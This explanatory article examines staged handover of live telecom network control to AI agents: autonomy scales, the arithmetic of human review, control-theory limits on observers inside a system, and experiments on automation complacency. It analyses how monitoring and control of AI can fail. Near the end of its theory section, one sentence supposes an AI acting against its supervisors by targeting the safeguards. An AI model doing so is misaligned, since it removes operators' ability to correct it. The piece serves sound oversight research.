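# Handing an AI system control of a live network in stages: risks and the limits of human oversight

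## What it means to hand a live network to an AI in stages

A live network, which engineers also call a production network, is a communications network in use, as opposed to a test network in a laboratory. It carries traffic such as phone calls, card payments and web pages, so a change to its settings immediately affects the people using it. Telecom operators and cloud companies have long used software to run parts of their networks. More recently they have begun to let AI systems help decide which changes to make, and most plan to do this gradually.

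The transfer has three stages. In supervised operation, the AI proposes each change, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. In semi-autonomous operation, the AI makes changes itself within set limits, while people watch and step in for exceptions. In fully autonomous operation, the AI makes all changes in all conditions, and the operator does not expect anyone to approve them or step in.

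The AI given control of a network is increasingly an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as commands that read or change the network. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. It contrasts OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's emphasis on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Both definitions assume more independence than an agent has in supervised operation, where the model plans and a person approves every change.

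### Routers, configuration changes and the way back in

A network consists largely of routers, machines that pass packets of data from link to link toward their destination. Each router holds a configuration, instructions that list its neighbours, the traffic it should accept and the paths it should prefer. A configuration change edits those instructions. Once the router loads the new version, it starts to send packets along a different path or drop them, often within seconds.

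The changes that matter most here are to routing policy. The internet is made up of separate networks whose routers exchange announcements using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). An announcement names a block of addresses, called a prefix, to which the sender can deliver traffic. Routing policy is the set of rules that determines which announcements a router accepts, prefers and passes on. A faulty rule can cause a route leak, in which the router passes on announcements that should have stayed private, and neighbouring networks treat it as a good path and send it traffic it was never meant to carry.

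Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, caused a route leak on January 22, 2026. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that an error in an automated routing-policy configuration made a single router in Miami leak prefixes for 25 minutes. Links on the company's backbone became congested, some customer traffic was lost or delayed, and firewall filters discarded some of the other traffic. The leak also affected outside networks by pulling their traffic through Miami. An automated system can cause this kind of failure without an AI agent if it promptly applies a wrong rule.

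Engineers inspect and repair network equipment through a set of connections called the management network. In some networks, these connections share links with customer traffic, which saves money but means the management network fails when those links fail. Out-of-band access, such as a separate mobile connection wired to a port on a router, lets engineers reach equipment even when the main network is down.

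The usual repair is a rollback, which restores the network's configuration from before the change. A rollback does not recover calls that dropped in the meantime. It also requires either a working path to the router or a timer inside the router that restores the old settings unless someone confirms the new ones.

### The closed loop, and where a person can stand

In a closed loop, a system measures the network, decides what to do, acts and measures the result without waiting for a person. TM Forum, a telecom industry association, sets out the cycle for handling faults in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). The system collects alarms, performance figures and logs, and identifies a fault or a developing risk. It then works out which services the fault affects and where the cause lies, generates a repair, applies it and checks whether it worked.

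What the industry calls intent sits above the loop and states a goal without specifying the method. For example, an operator might require that delay on payment traffic stay under 50 milliseconds without naming a route. Translating that requirement into network operations is a separate task. In iTecSpec's *Concepts and background*, which reproduces text from the mobile-standards body 3GPP, intent handling also includes checking whether the network has met the goal, so whoever handles the intent also judges success.

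People describe human oversight in terms of this loop. With a human in the loop, the cycle halts at some step until a person acts, so the loop is no longer strictly closed. With a human on the loop, the cycle runs by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, it runs without real-time supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses these three positions as the low, medium and high grades of autonomy in a scoring scheme for company AI agents. These grades correspond to supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation.

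### One routing change, three times

Suppose an operator has two links to the rest of the internet, one in a northern city and one in a southern city. One evening the northern link fills up and delay rises. To fix this, the operator changes the routing policy so that some outgoing traffic uses the southern link instead. If too much traffic moves, the southern link fills up. If the change also loosens the rule on what the router announces to its neighbours, it causes a route leak.

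In supervised operation, the AI detects the rising delay, traces it to the full link and drafts the edit, ideally with a forecast of the load on both links. An engineer then receives an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action by an AI agent. Even at this stage, software usually loads the approved change. If delay doesn't drop, the AI can propose a rollback, which also needs approval, or the engineer can log in and restore the old settings by hand. Requiring approval can delay the fix. If the engineer is busy for 20 minutes, customers put up with the congestion for those 20 minutes.

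In semi-autonomous operation, the operator sets limits in advance. For example, the AI may move up to a fifth of the traffic between the two links, but it may not alter what the router announces, and it must revert if packet loss passes a threshold. Within those limits, it detects the congestion, chooses a remedy and applies it. The engineer sees a line on a dashboard, or an alert if the case falls outside the limits. Both the AI and the engineer can undo the change, but the engineer now comes to it after it has taken effect. Before reversing anything, the engineer has to notice that something is wrong and work out which of many automatic changes caused it.

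Australia has a working system of roughly this type. NBN Co, the national broadband company, and the equipment maker Ericsson use an AI agent on a fixed wireless network to deal with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). The agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, then generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. Ericsson says this happens without human intervention in the standard operational flow, so anything outside that flow still needs someone on duty.

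In fully autonomous operation, the AI handles the northern link under every condition, including those nobody foresaw when the operator wrote the limits. It detects problems, decides what to do, acts, and handles any rollback itself. People may keep a log and an emergency switch. The switch stops the agent but doesn't undo its changes, so the router keeps running the last policy it loaded, and someone still has to find and repair the fault.

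This example shows the difference between control and oversight, two words that people often use interchangeably. Control is the power to stop or change what a system does before the harm is done. Oversight is watching, reviewing and correcting a system, which may happen before, during or after it acts. An engineer who refuses a bad edit at the approval prompt has exercised both. If the engineer instead spots a route leak and ends it after 25 minutes, they have overseen the system but had no control over the damage done in that time. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system in time, or at all.

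### Four scales of autonomy

The habit of grading automation goes back to work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles, and proposed ten levels. Later authors usually print them in a condensed form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
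2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

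Supervised operation is level 5. If the engineer is away, a routing change waits for their return at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the two levels could look almost identical on a screen. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told, which matters a good deal to anyone who has to decide whether to intervene.

A single ladder also has to treat the whole job as one thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four settings can differ within one system. In supervised operation of the northern link, for example, measurement, diagnosis and implementation are almost entirely automatic, but a person selects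 the action. The paper recommends that designers choose the settings chiefly by their effect on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. It also notes that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. An engineer who goes from writing routing policy to reviewing it may have a harder job.

TM Forum uses nearly the same division for telecom networks. Its taxonomy has six levels, 0 to 5, and assigns each of five activities to people, the system or both: execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent. At Level 0 people do all five. At Level 1 the system shares execution and awareness. At Level 2 it executes alone and shares awareness and analysis, while people still decide. At Level 3 it also handles awareness alone and shares decisions. At Level 4 it handles everything except intent, which it shares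 with people, and at Level 5 it handles intent too. Levels 1 to 4 apply only to selected scenarios, each of which is one operational task in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. A company can therefore truthfully announce Level 4 while its engineers still write routing policy by hand. Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3 overall.

The taxonomy assigns some tasks to human and system together without specifying how they share them. According to the definitions for 3GPP's parallel table, given in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, the pattern of collaboration on shared tasks depends on the scenario, and the framework does not address it. A shared decision at Level 3 might therefore mean that the engineer must approve a routing change, that the engineer can veto it, or that the engineer and the system each handle some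 of the cases. Determining who has the final say requires a more specific document than the level table.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes that question more central to its scale, naming each level after the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who can pause the agent and ask for changes while it leads, but may have no way to take over directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot proceed alone or when a consequential action needs sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

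Neither scale was built around the three stages, so the match below is approximate.

| Stage | Level in TM Forum | What it leaves to people | Level in Feng and colleagues | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised operation | 2, and 3 where a person makes the final decision | Choosing the change and setting the goal | 1 (operator); also 2 and 3 (collaborator, consultant) if the user clears every step | Planning the work, or reviewing and correcting the agent's plan |
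| Semi-autonomous operation | 3 where the system may decide some cases; 4 | At Level 4, a share in setting goals, plus exceptions and some high-risk commands | 4 (approver) | Resolving blockers and signing off consequential actions |
| Fully autonomous operation | 5 | No assigned activity | 5 (observer) | Reading logs and using an off-switch |

The two scales differ at level 4. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, the edit to routing policy on the northern link would very likely count as consequential, so the agent would stop for human approval. At level 4 of TM Forum's taxonomy, the system both decides and executes, and humans set the goal. An engineer who assumed the first meaning on a network built on the second would expect an approval prompt, but the system would make the change without one.

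The blueprint narrows the difference. Its introduction presents Level 4 as "true autonomous decision-making", but its target for fault handling keeps manual review for certain repairs, lists the review of high-risk commands among the exceptions to automation, and provides for staff to take over where necessary. So the two versions of level 4 agree about the northern link only if someone has put routing-policy edits on the list of high-risk commands. An outsider can probably learn more from the length of that list than from the level. If the list covers every configuration change, both versions become supervised operation. If the agent has to judge for itself what belongs on the list, it may find it hard to recognise reliably which of its actions are consequential, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

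Sources also disagree somewhat about level 5, the top level. In Feng and colleagues' definition, a user still makes the initial request, whereas TM Forum's system handles intent itself. The 3GPP version for fault management, in iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*, removes human intervention and predefined human instructions but adds that a person "can optionally supervise" the actions the system generates. It is unclear what optional supervision would involve if nobody in the control room is assigned to do it.

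### Capability, permission and reach

All four scales grade how work is divided between people and the machine. They don't measure how well the machine does its share or how bad a mistake could be. People discussing AI in networks tend to confuse these three things, so it helps to have a separate word for each.

Capability is what a system can do, such as telling a full link from a failing one or writing a correct routing rule. Permission is what the operator allows it to do, including which commands it may issue, which routers it may log in to and which actions need approval first. Reach is how much damage the system could do with those permissions.

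Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one run alone on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator might process calculations all day without supervision and still have very little power to change anything.

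Permission to act alone does not determine how much of the network an agent can affect, either. Suppose two agents are built on the same model. One restarts individual customers' home routers without approval, and the other edits routing policy on the backbone only after an engineer approves. The first has more autonomy by any of the four scales, but one mistaken approval of the second could disconnect more people than the first would in a year. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests of whether an agent can finish a dangerous task alone. If a level 4 agent fails only because it needs a simple approval, its risk is close to that of a level 5 agent that succeeds.

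The ARC framework, by Liu and colleagues, makes this separation by scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. These include autonomy, action authority (from read-only access to full power to execute transactions), system reach (how many systems the agent can get into), blast radius (how many people a failure would affect) and reversibility. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, however low its other scores are. The backbone agent would score 1 for autonomy, because a person approves everything. It would still be in the highest tier, because it would score 3 for blast radius, since its effects are public, and arguably 3 for reversibility, since a routing error can cascade into other networks.

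These dimensions come from existing governance frameworks, not accident records, so the cut-offs are a matter of judgment. The Cloudflare leak suggests that reach should be scored separately, because a faulty policy on one router in one city disrupted traffic for networks that had no part in the change.

An agent's permissions are also set in two places, its instructions and its login, and the two can differ. An operator may instruct an agent not to change the northern router's announcements, for example, while the agent's login still allows it to. The login determines what the agent can actually do, because the router enforces the login's limits even if the agent ignores its instructions.

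Of the parts of a network that an agent can affect, the management network most directly affects whether people can recover from a mistake. An agent may have permission to change it, or may affect it indirectly by rerouting links that it shares with customer traffic. The engineer on duty is then an observer inside the system, meaning a person or monitoring program whose view of the network, or means of acting on it, depends on that same network. In supervised operation, the engineer can refuse a bad edit before the router loads it. Once the AI applies changes itself, the engineer has to notice the bad edit on a screen that gets its data through the network, then reverse it over a connection that the edit may already have cut.

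## Why observers inside a system may fail to control it, in theory

The theoretical argument that people may be unable to control a network from inside it has four steps:

1. People control a system only if they can detect a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm is done.
2. Each stage of autonomy makes changes faster and more numerous, so people have less time for each one.
3. Supervisors see the network, and act on it, through the network itself.
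4. The worst failures can therefore also remove the means of correcting them.

The argument's first step is close to a definition of control. Whether an AI multiplies changes, and whether supervisors depend on the network they supervise, varies between operators. Where supervisors do depend on the network, it follows that they can fail to control it, but logic can't establish how often they do.

### The timing inequality

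The requirement on time can be written as an inequality:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Suppose the AI moves too much traffic off the northern link, and ten minutes later the overloaded southern link starts to drop card payments. An alarm sounds four minutes after the move. The engineer takes five minutes to find the change responsible and two to reverse it, for a total of eleven minutes, so payments fail for one minute. A faster alarm or a one-command rollback would have prevented the failure. But if the AI made thirty other changes in the same period, finding the right one would probably take longer than five minutes.

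*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists this mismatch of speeds among the main ways supervision fails. It argues that a human supervisor needs enough time to understand the problem as well as to react. Decision time is therefore the hardest part to shorten. Software can cut detection and action to seconds, but it can't similarly speed up an engineer who has to work out why a link is full.

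"Time to harm" also needs a threshold for how much harm counts. A route leak harms somebody from its first second, so if all harm counts, no response after the fact is fast enough. In practice, operators tolerate some damage. Engineers might be able to prevent a day-long national outage but not a half-hour disruption in one city.

Approving changes in advance gives a reviewer time to catch a bad one, because a change cannot cause harm until the router loads it. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad change from the proposal. Preset limits can control a system that runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which engineers control by specifying its limits beforehand and building them into the machine. Correction must still be faster than the harm it is meant to prevent, but a person need not do the correcting.

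Speed can also help the operator. An AI that reroutes traffic within seconds of a cable break may prevent harm that an engineer would have been too late to stop. This is probably the best argument for letting the AI act without human approval, but it applies to faults the AI itself causes only if the AI or another program recognises the mistake.

### How many changes people can review

Arithmetic can test the claim that autonomy leaves people less time. If an AI proposes 600 changes an hour and a proper review takes two minutes, each hour's changes take 1,200 minutes to review, so the operator needs 20 reviewers working at once. Keeping 20 on duty around the clock would take 84 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or breaks. With ten reviewers on duty, the backlog grows by 300 changes an hour. A single reviewer would have to review each change in six seconds to keep up.

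The figure of 600 is an illustration, and operators can reduce the work of review. If the changes come as 12 batches of 50 near-identical edits, and each batch takes ten minutes to review, two reviewers are enough. The drawback is that one mistaken approval then affects 50 routers. Operators can also cap the rate of changes. Supervised operation already caps it, because the network can't change faster than people approve. Semi-autonomous operation removes that cap but doesn't force the number of changes up, so whether it rises has to be established by observation.

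The usual compromise is to review a sample. When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. One reviewer who checks 30 of the 600 changes an hour covers 5%. If that reviewer recognises 80% of the faulty changes in the sample and can correct 90% of those, the product is 3.6%. If one change in a hundred is faulty, the AI makes 60 faulty changes over ten hours, and the reviewer corrects about two.

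A random sample is much better at measuring how often the AI errs. In eight hours the reviewer sees 240 changes, with a 91% chance that they include at least one of the faulty ones. Sampling works less well for rare disasters. At 600 changes an hour, a kind of error that occurs once in 100,000 changes turns up about once a week, but a 5% sample includes one only about once in 20 weeks. The operator would probably learn of it from an outage first. Reviewing the riskiest 5% would work better, provided that something can identify them in advance.

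Even reviewing every change can miss faults that arise from combinations. Two changes may each be harmless but together fill a link, and 600 changes contain 179,700 possible pairs. Reviewing every change only after it has taken effect also gives the operator oversight rather than control.

### Enough different responses

A fast supervisor also needs a response that fits the problem. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) analysed this as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player represents the disturbance and chooses a row. The other represents the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

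Suppose evening traffic exceeds the northern link's capacity by 10, 20, 30 or 40 gigabits a second. The engineer has two prepared responses, which move 10 or 30 gigabits a second to the southern link. The cells show the excess left on the northern link, with a minus sign where the engineer has moved more than necessary.

| Excess traffic | Move 10 | Move 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 20 | 10 | −10 |
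| 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 |

The engineer can reach exactly 0 when the excess is 10 or 30, but not when it is 20 or 40, and would need four responses to reach 0 every time. Ashby proved that if a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and no outcome appears twice in a column, the regulator can't bring the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*, which here is 4/2 = 2. This is because each column can supply a given outcome for only one row, so *c* columns can supply it for at most *c* rows. Ashby calls the number of possibilities their variety and usually measures it as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of outcomes is then at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses, which is known as the law of requisite variety.

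The bound depends mainly on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. Suppose the southern link has plenty of room, so moving too much traffic does no harm, and the engineer cares only whether the northern link is congested. Moving 40 gigabits then works for all four rows, so the engineer needs only one response. Ashby allowed for repeats by lowering the bound by log *k* when each outcome appears *k* times in its column. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this reduction buffering, and they reject the popular version of the law in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment of foods and poisons by moving about at random either more or less, its only two actions.

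An approval prompt also gives the engineer only two options, to allow a change or refuse it. That is enough when refusing leaves the network in an acceptable state. But if the northern link is already overloaded and the AI has proposed the wrong fix, refusing leaves the link congested, and the engineer needs the access and skill to write a different change.

Ashby also inferred that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to pass on information. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can together deliver 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what complete regulation would require. A control room that receives a few summary figures about a network of thousands of routers is in a similar position if the missing details call for different responses.

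Ashby noted that the law concerns the possible arrangements in a table and doesn't depend on experiment. No new device can overturn it, but it tells us nothing about a particular network until somebody fills in the table for that network. The law alone doesn't show that human supervisors have too few responses. For ordinary faults, it is even a reason to automate, because an AI adds to the responses available to an operator. But the AI also makes the supervisor's job harder, because its own mistakes are now among the disturbances.

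### What a sensor misses

A supervisor has to know which row of the table applies before choosing a response. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea in 1960 for linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the variables' present values.

Take two queues of waiting packets, one at the northern router and one at the southern, and a sensor that reads only the northern queue. Each minute half of the northern queue remains, and a fifth of the southern queue's length spills over into it:

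northern queue next minute = 0.5 × northern queue now + 0.2 × southern queue now

If the sensor reads 100 and then 70, the remainder of the northern queue accounts for 50. The other 20 came from the south, so the southern queue must have held 100 packets. The system is therefore observable, even though the sensor is far from the southern router. Without the spillover, the readings would be 100, 50, 25 whether the southern queue was empty or doubling every minute, and no computation could distinguish the two cases from those readings.

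The present reading depends on the two present queues with weights (1, 0), and the reading a minute later depends on them with weights (0.5, 0.2). By Kalman's condition, a two-variable system with one sensor is observable exactly when neither row of weights is a multiple of the other. Without spillover, the later row is (0.5, 0), which is half of the earlier one, so the later reading adds no information.

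The test assumes that the engineer knows the weights, that they stay fixed and that the readings contain no noise. Manheim and Homewood cite Kalman's early work for the similar point that control relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. An AI that edits routing policy changes the system while people are trying to observe it. If an edit halves the spillover from 0.2 to 0.1, a southern queue of 100 packets produces a second reading of 60. An engineer who still uses 0.2 will calculate that the southern queue holds 50 packets, half the true number, and will see no sign of the error on the screen.

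Operators can, however, install a second sensor at the southern router, and large networks have thousands of sensors. Some hidden parts of a system are also harmless, such as a queue that drains by itself. A supervisor may need only some combination of the variables, such as the total backlog, which can be recoverable even when the full state isn't. But operators may still fail to control a system that passes the test. The data may be sufficient in principle, but the person on duty may not do the calculation, or the readings may travel over a link that has just failed.

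### What an observer cannot tell about a system it belongs to

Adding sensors can't remove every blind spot if the sensors and the computer that reads them are part of the system. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly.

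For classical systems, Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, gives the plain reason: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Imagine a network that consists of three memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a monitoring program that occupies two of them. The network has eight possible states and the monitor has four, so at least two states of the network must look the same to the monitor. A further memory cell for the monitor doesn't help, because the whole then has sixteen states and the monitor eight. (Mayburov disputes what Breuer went on to conclude about quantum measurement, which has no bearing on routers.)

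Breuer's theorem concerns an observer that tries to distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, including the observer's own states. No network engineer needs that much detail, since two states that the monitor can't tell apart may differ only in one packet's position in a queue and be equally harmless. The theorem also applies more directly to a monitoring program on a router than to the engineer who reads its output, because the engineer depends on the network for information but isn't part of it. The theorem therefore rules out a monitor inside the network that knows the network's state completely, but it doesn't settle whether such a monitor can detect every outage.

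In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study what such observers can learn. They model the observer and the object as classical particles, and the observer can learn only through physical interactions that leave a record in its own state. Although the model is deterministic, many of its observers face hard limits. An observer can learn at most half of the object's variables if its record is its entire physical state and it starts with only partial information about the measuring system's initial state. The limits are more severe for predicting the object's future than for reconstructing its past.

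These numbers are specific to the toy model, which also leaves out the choice of what to measure and what to do with the result. But one of its premises, which Gonda and colleagues stress, does apply to control rooms. A record doesn't by itself determine what the observer knows. The observer also has to know what interaction produced the record and what state the measuring system might have started in. A dashboard that shows zero errors may mean there are no errors, or that the error counter has stopped.

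In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derived limits that don't depend on the laws of physics. They rule out perfect prediction of the future, even in a classical universe without chaos and no matter how much someone knows about the present. This is again a limit only on perfection. Engineers have always worked with predictions that are good enough, so it is a weak argument that supervisors will fail.

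### Oversight, control and the single loop

Manheim and Homewood ask what organisations provide when they promise human supervision. They reviewed how writers on management, weapons and AI use the words "control" and "oversight", found the usage confused, and proposed a distinction. They define control as operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation, such as preset limits, sandboxes and shutdown procedures. Oversight takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and includes audits, incident reports, liability and appeals. It finds failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight can stop a failure in progress only by triggering a control, so a person who watches for alarms needs a working way to stop the AI.

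The boundary between control and oversight isn't sharp. They also recognise "active oversight", in which people watch in real time and intervene, and most people would call that control when it works. A factory line with a human inspector can count as an automated line under oversight or as one system with a human in the loop, and management decides which. They ask whoever decides to document which risk each measure addresses, what has to be true for it to work and how it can fail. Having a person in the loop is not evidence of control on its own. Someone whose job is to approve a decision the software has in effect already made provides what they call a veneer of oversight.

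Real-time oversight can fail because observers lack understanding as well as because they lack time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an AI model that edits code in a complex system. Tests can check the edits, but watching them in real time achieves little, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Routing policy seems similar, since the effect of even a two-line edit depends on how neighbouring networks respond.

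Their criticism of autonomy levels starts from the same idea. Drawing on a review by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, they argue that the levels assume a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with a person either inside or outside it. Orienting means working out what the observations mean, and they hold that nearly all the complexity lies there, yet the levels focus on who decides and who acts. Suppose delay rises on the northern link because the hardware is failing, but the AI attributes it to evening traffic. The engineer has full power to approve or reject the AI's proposal, but it is a sensible proposal for the wrong problem. A scale of autonomy would still class this as supervised operation, the safest stage.

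This objection fits Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level ladder best. Parasuraman and colleagues' model and TM Forum's taxonomy both grade analysis separately from decision, so they show when the diagnosis has passed to the machine, but not whether the person who keeps the decision understands the diagnosis. Manheim and Homewood argue from literature and examples, and don't measure how often supervision fails in either way. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but warn against relying on oversight or control for many of the autonomous systems that people now propose.

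### The case against closing the loop

Gordon Worley makes a more general argument in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. In control theory, an open-loop system carries out a plan without regard to the results, while a closed-loop system uses the results to decide its next action. Worley argues that an open-loop system can't get better at its goal unless someone outside changes it, which gives a person an opportunity to apply judgement. A closed-loop system can observe how well it is doing and adjust, so that opportunity may never arise. Worley therefore proposes limits, perhaps a moratorium, on AI that modifies its own behaviour without a human in the loop, and guesses, without a supporting calculation, that this would make people 20% safer.

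This idea is narrower than the telecom industry's closed loop. An agent that applies fixed rules to the northern link all night runs a closed loop in the industry's sense, but it doesn't improve itself. If it keeps notes on which remedies worked and consults them the next evening, it comes closer to what worries Worley, even though nobody has retrained the model.

Worley himself lists several problems with the proposal, two of which are important for networks. First, a system can look open at one level but be closed at another, as with a language model whose weights never change but which adapts through its memory. Second, two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one. Suppose an operator has one AI that reads alarms and writes repair tickets, and another that carries out any tickets it receives. Each waits for outside input. Connecting them closes the loop, possibly without anyone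 having decided to grant more autonomy.

A commenter on the essay replied that such closed loops are already common. Advanced process manufacturing has used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep them safe by setting upper and lower limits on each adjustment and restricting its rate and direction. This example is a good argument against a general ban, and it supports closed loops whose limits someone can write down and a machine can enforce. It is less reassuring about routing, because a process controller adjusts a known set of valves and temperatures, whereas an agent with a login can issue any command the login permits.

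### What a supervisor can do without

Most of the formal results concern complete knowledge or exact correction, but supervisors can manage with much less: a few coarse measurements, a channel that doesn't depend on the network, and a safe state to fall back on. Each answers part of the argument but has its own weakness.

To decide whether to intervene, an engineer may only need to know whether test payments sent from outside the network go through, not the length of every queue. A few such measurements avoid Breuer's limit and make Kalman's condition much easier to meet. But coarse measurements are less useful for finding the cause of a problem. They also miss harm that hasn't yet reached customers, such as a backup link that the AI has filled, so engineers have less time to respond.

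With an independent channel, supervisors don't have to see and act through the network they are supervising. Suppose that a failure severe enough to cut off the management network happens once a year, and that a separate channel is out of order 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. Engineers would then lose both about once a century. If the channel shares a critical component with the main network, they would lose both every year. The shared component may be easy to overlook. For example, the backup connection might use the operator's own mobile service, or the login server might sit behind the failed routers. The Rogers and Facebook outages both involved shared dependence.

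A safe state reduces the number of responses that people need. In Ashby's table, a rollback is a column in which the same acceptable outcome appears in many rows, because restoring last night's configuration undoes any bad edit since then, even if no one has diagnosed it. If a timer in the router triggers the rollback after five minutes without confirmation, and serious harm takes ten, the inequality holds even when every engineer has lost access.

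The timer is only as reliable as the confirmation. If the AI confirms its own changes, a bad edit becomes permanent whenever the AI mistakes it for a good one. A rollback also can't repair a severed cable, and last night's configuration may no longer suit the network if other things have changed since. Manheim and Homewood discuss a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong, which works only if someone is there to notice. A network can't stop harmlessly, because the harm is done once it stops carrying traffic, so its safe state has to be a working configuration that people have tested and kept up to date.

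Ashby also distinguished active from passive defence. A fencer survives by watching the opponent and parrying each thrust, while a tortoise relies on its shell, which blocks many kinds of blow without information about any of them. An engineer who supervises 600 changes an hour is in the fencer's position, while a router that rejects any announcement missing from an approved list works like the shell. Nobody has to detect a bad announcement or decide how to respond, and the router needs no connection to the control room, as long as the agent's login can't edit the list. However, the list protects only against dangers its writer foresaw, and it also blocks legitimate changes that nobody anticipated.

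These replies show that supervisors inside a system won't inevitably lose control of it. They still can, because each safeguard depends on its design and upkeep, and on people noticing when it has stopped working. This all assumes that the AI only makes mistakes; an AI that acted against its supervisors could also target the safeguards.

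## Experiments on people who supervise automated machinery

Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines long before anyone proposed letting an AI agent run a network. Much of this research tests ideas from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People then get the hardest cases, while automation takes away the everyday practice and current knowledge they need to handle them.

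### What Bainbridge predicted

Bainbridge considered plants where a computer runs normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She expected that person to be out of practice. Earlier studies had compared operators as they moved a process to a new level. Experienced operators took few actions and the output moved smoothly, but beginners made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when taking over a process that is already going wrong.

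The person would also lack current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge doubted that people could watch for trouble reliably. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

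Finally, automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If hardware on the northern link were slowly failing, for example, an AI that kept moving traffic to the southern link would hold delay at normal levels until that link was full too.

Bainbridge based the paper on other people's studies and her own knowledge of industrial plants, and ran no experiment for it. Later researchers have tested her predictions about monitoring automation and taking over from it far more thoroughly than her prediction about skill.

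### Missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching what it missed.

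The researchers called this complacency. Constant reliability produced it even when that reliability was low, so high reliability alone doesn't explain it. When monitoring was their only task, participants showed no complacency and detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

That last result counts somewhat against Bainbridge's prediction about vigilance, though each session lasted only half an hour, and malfunctions were probably much more frequent than serious faults are in a well-run network. The result also suggests that divided attention is a large part of the problem. An engineer who watches an AI's changes while answering customer tickets is in the same position as the people who did badly. Having one person do nothing but watch the changes would probably help, at least for the first half hour of a shift.

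### Awareness and recovery

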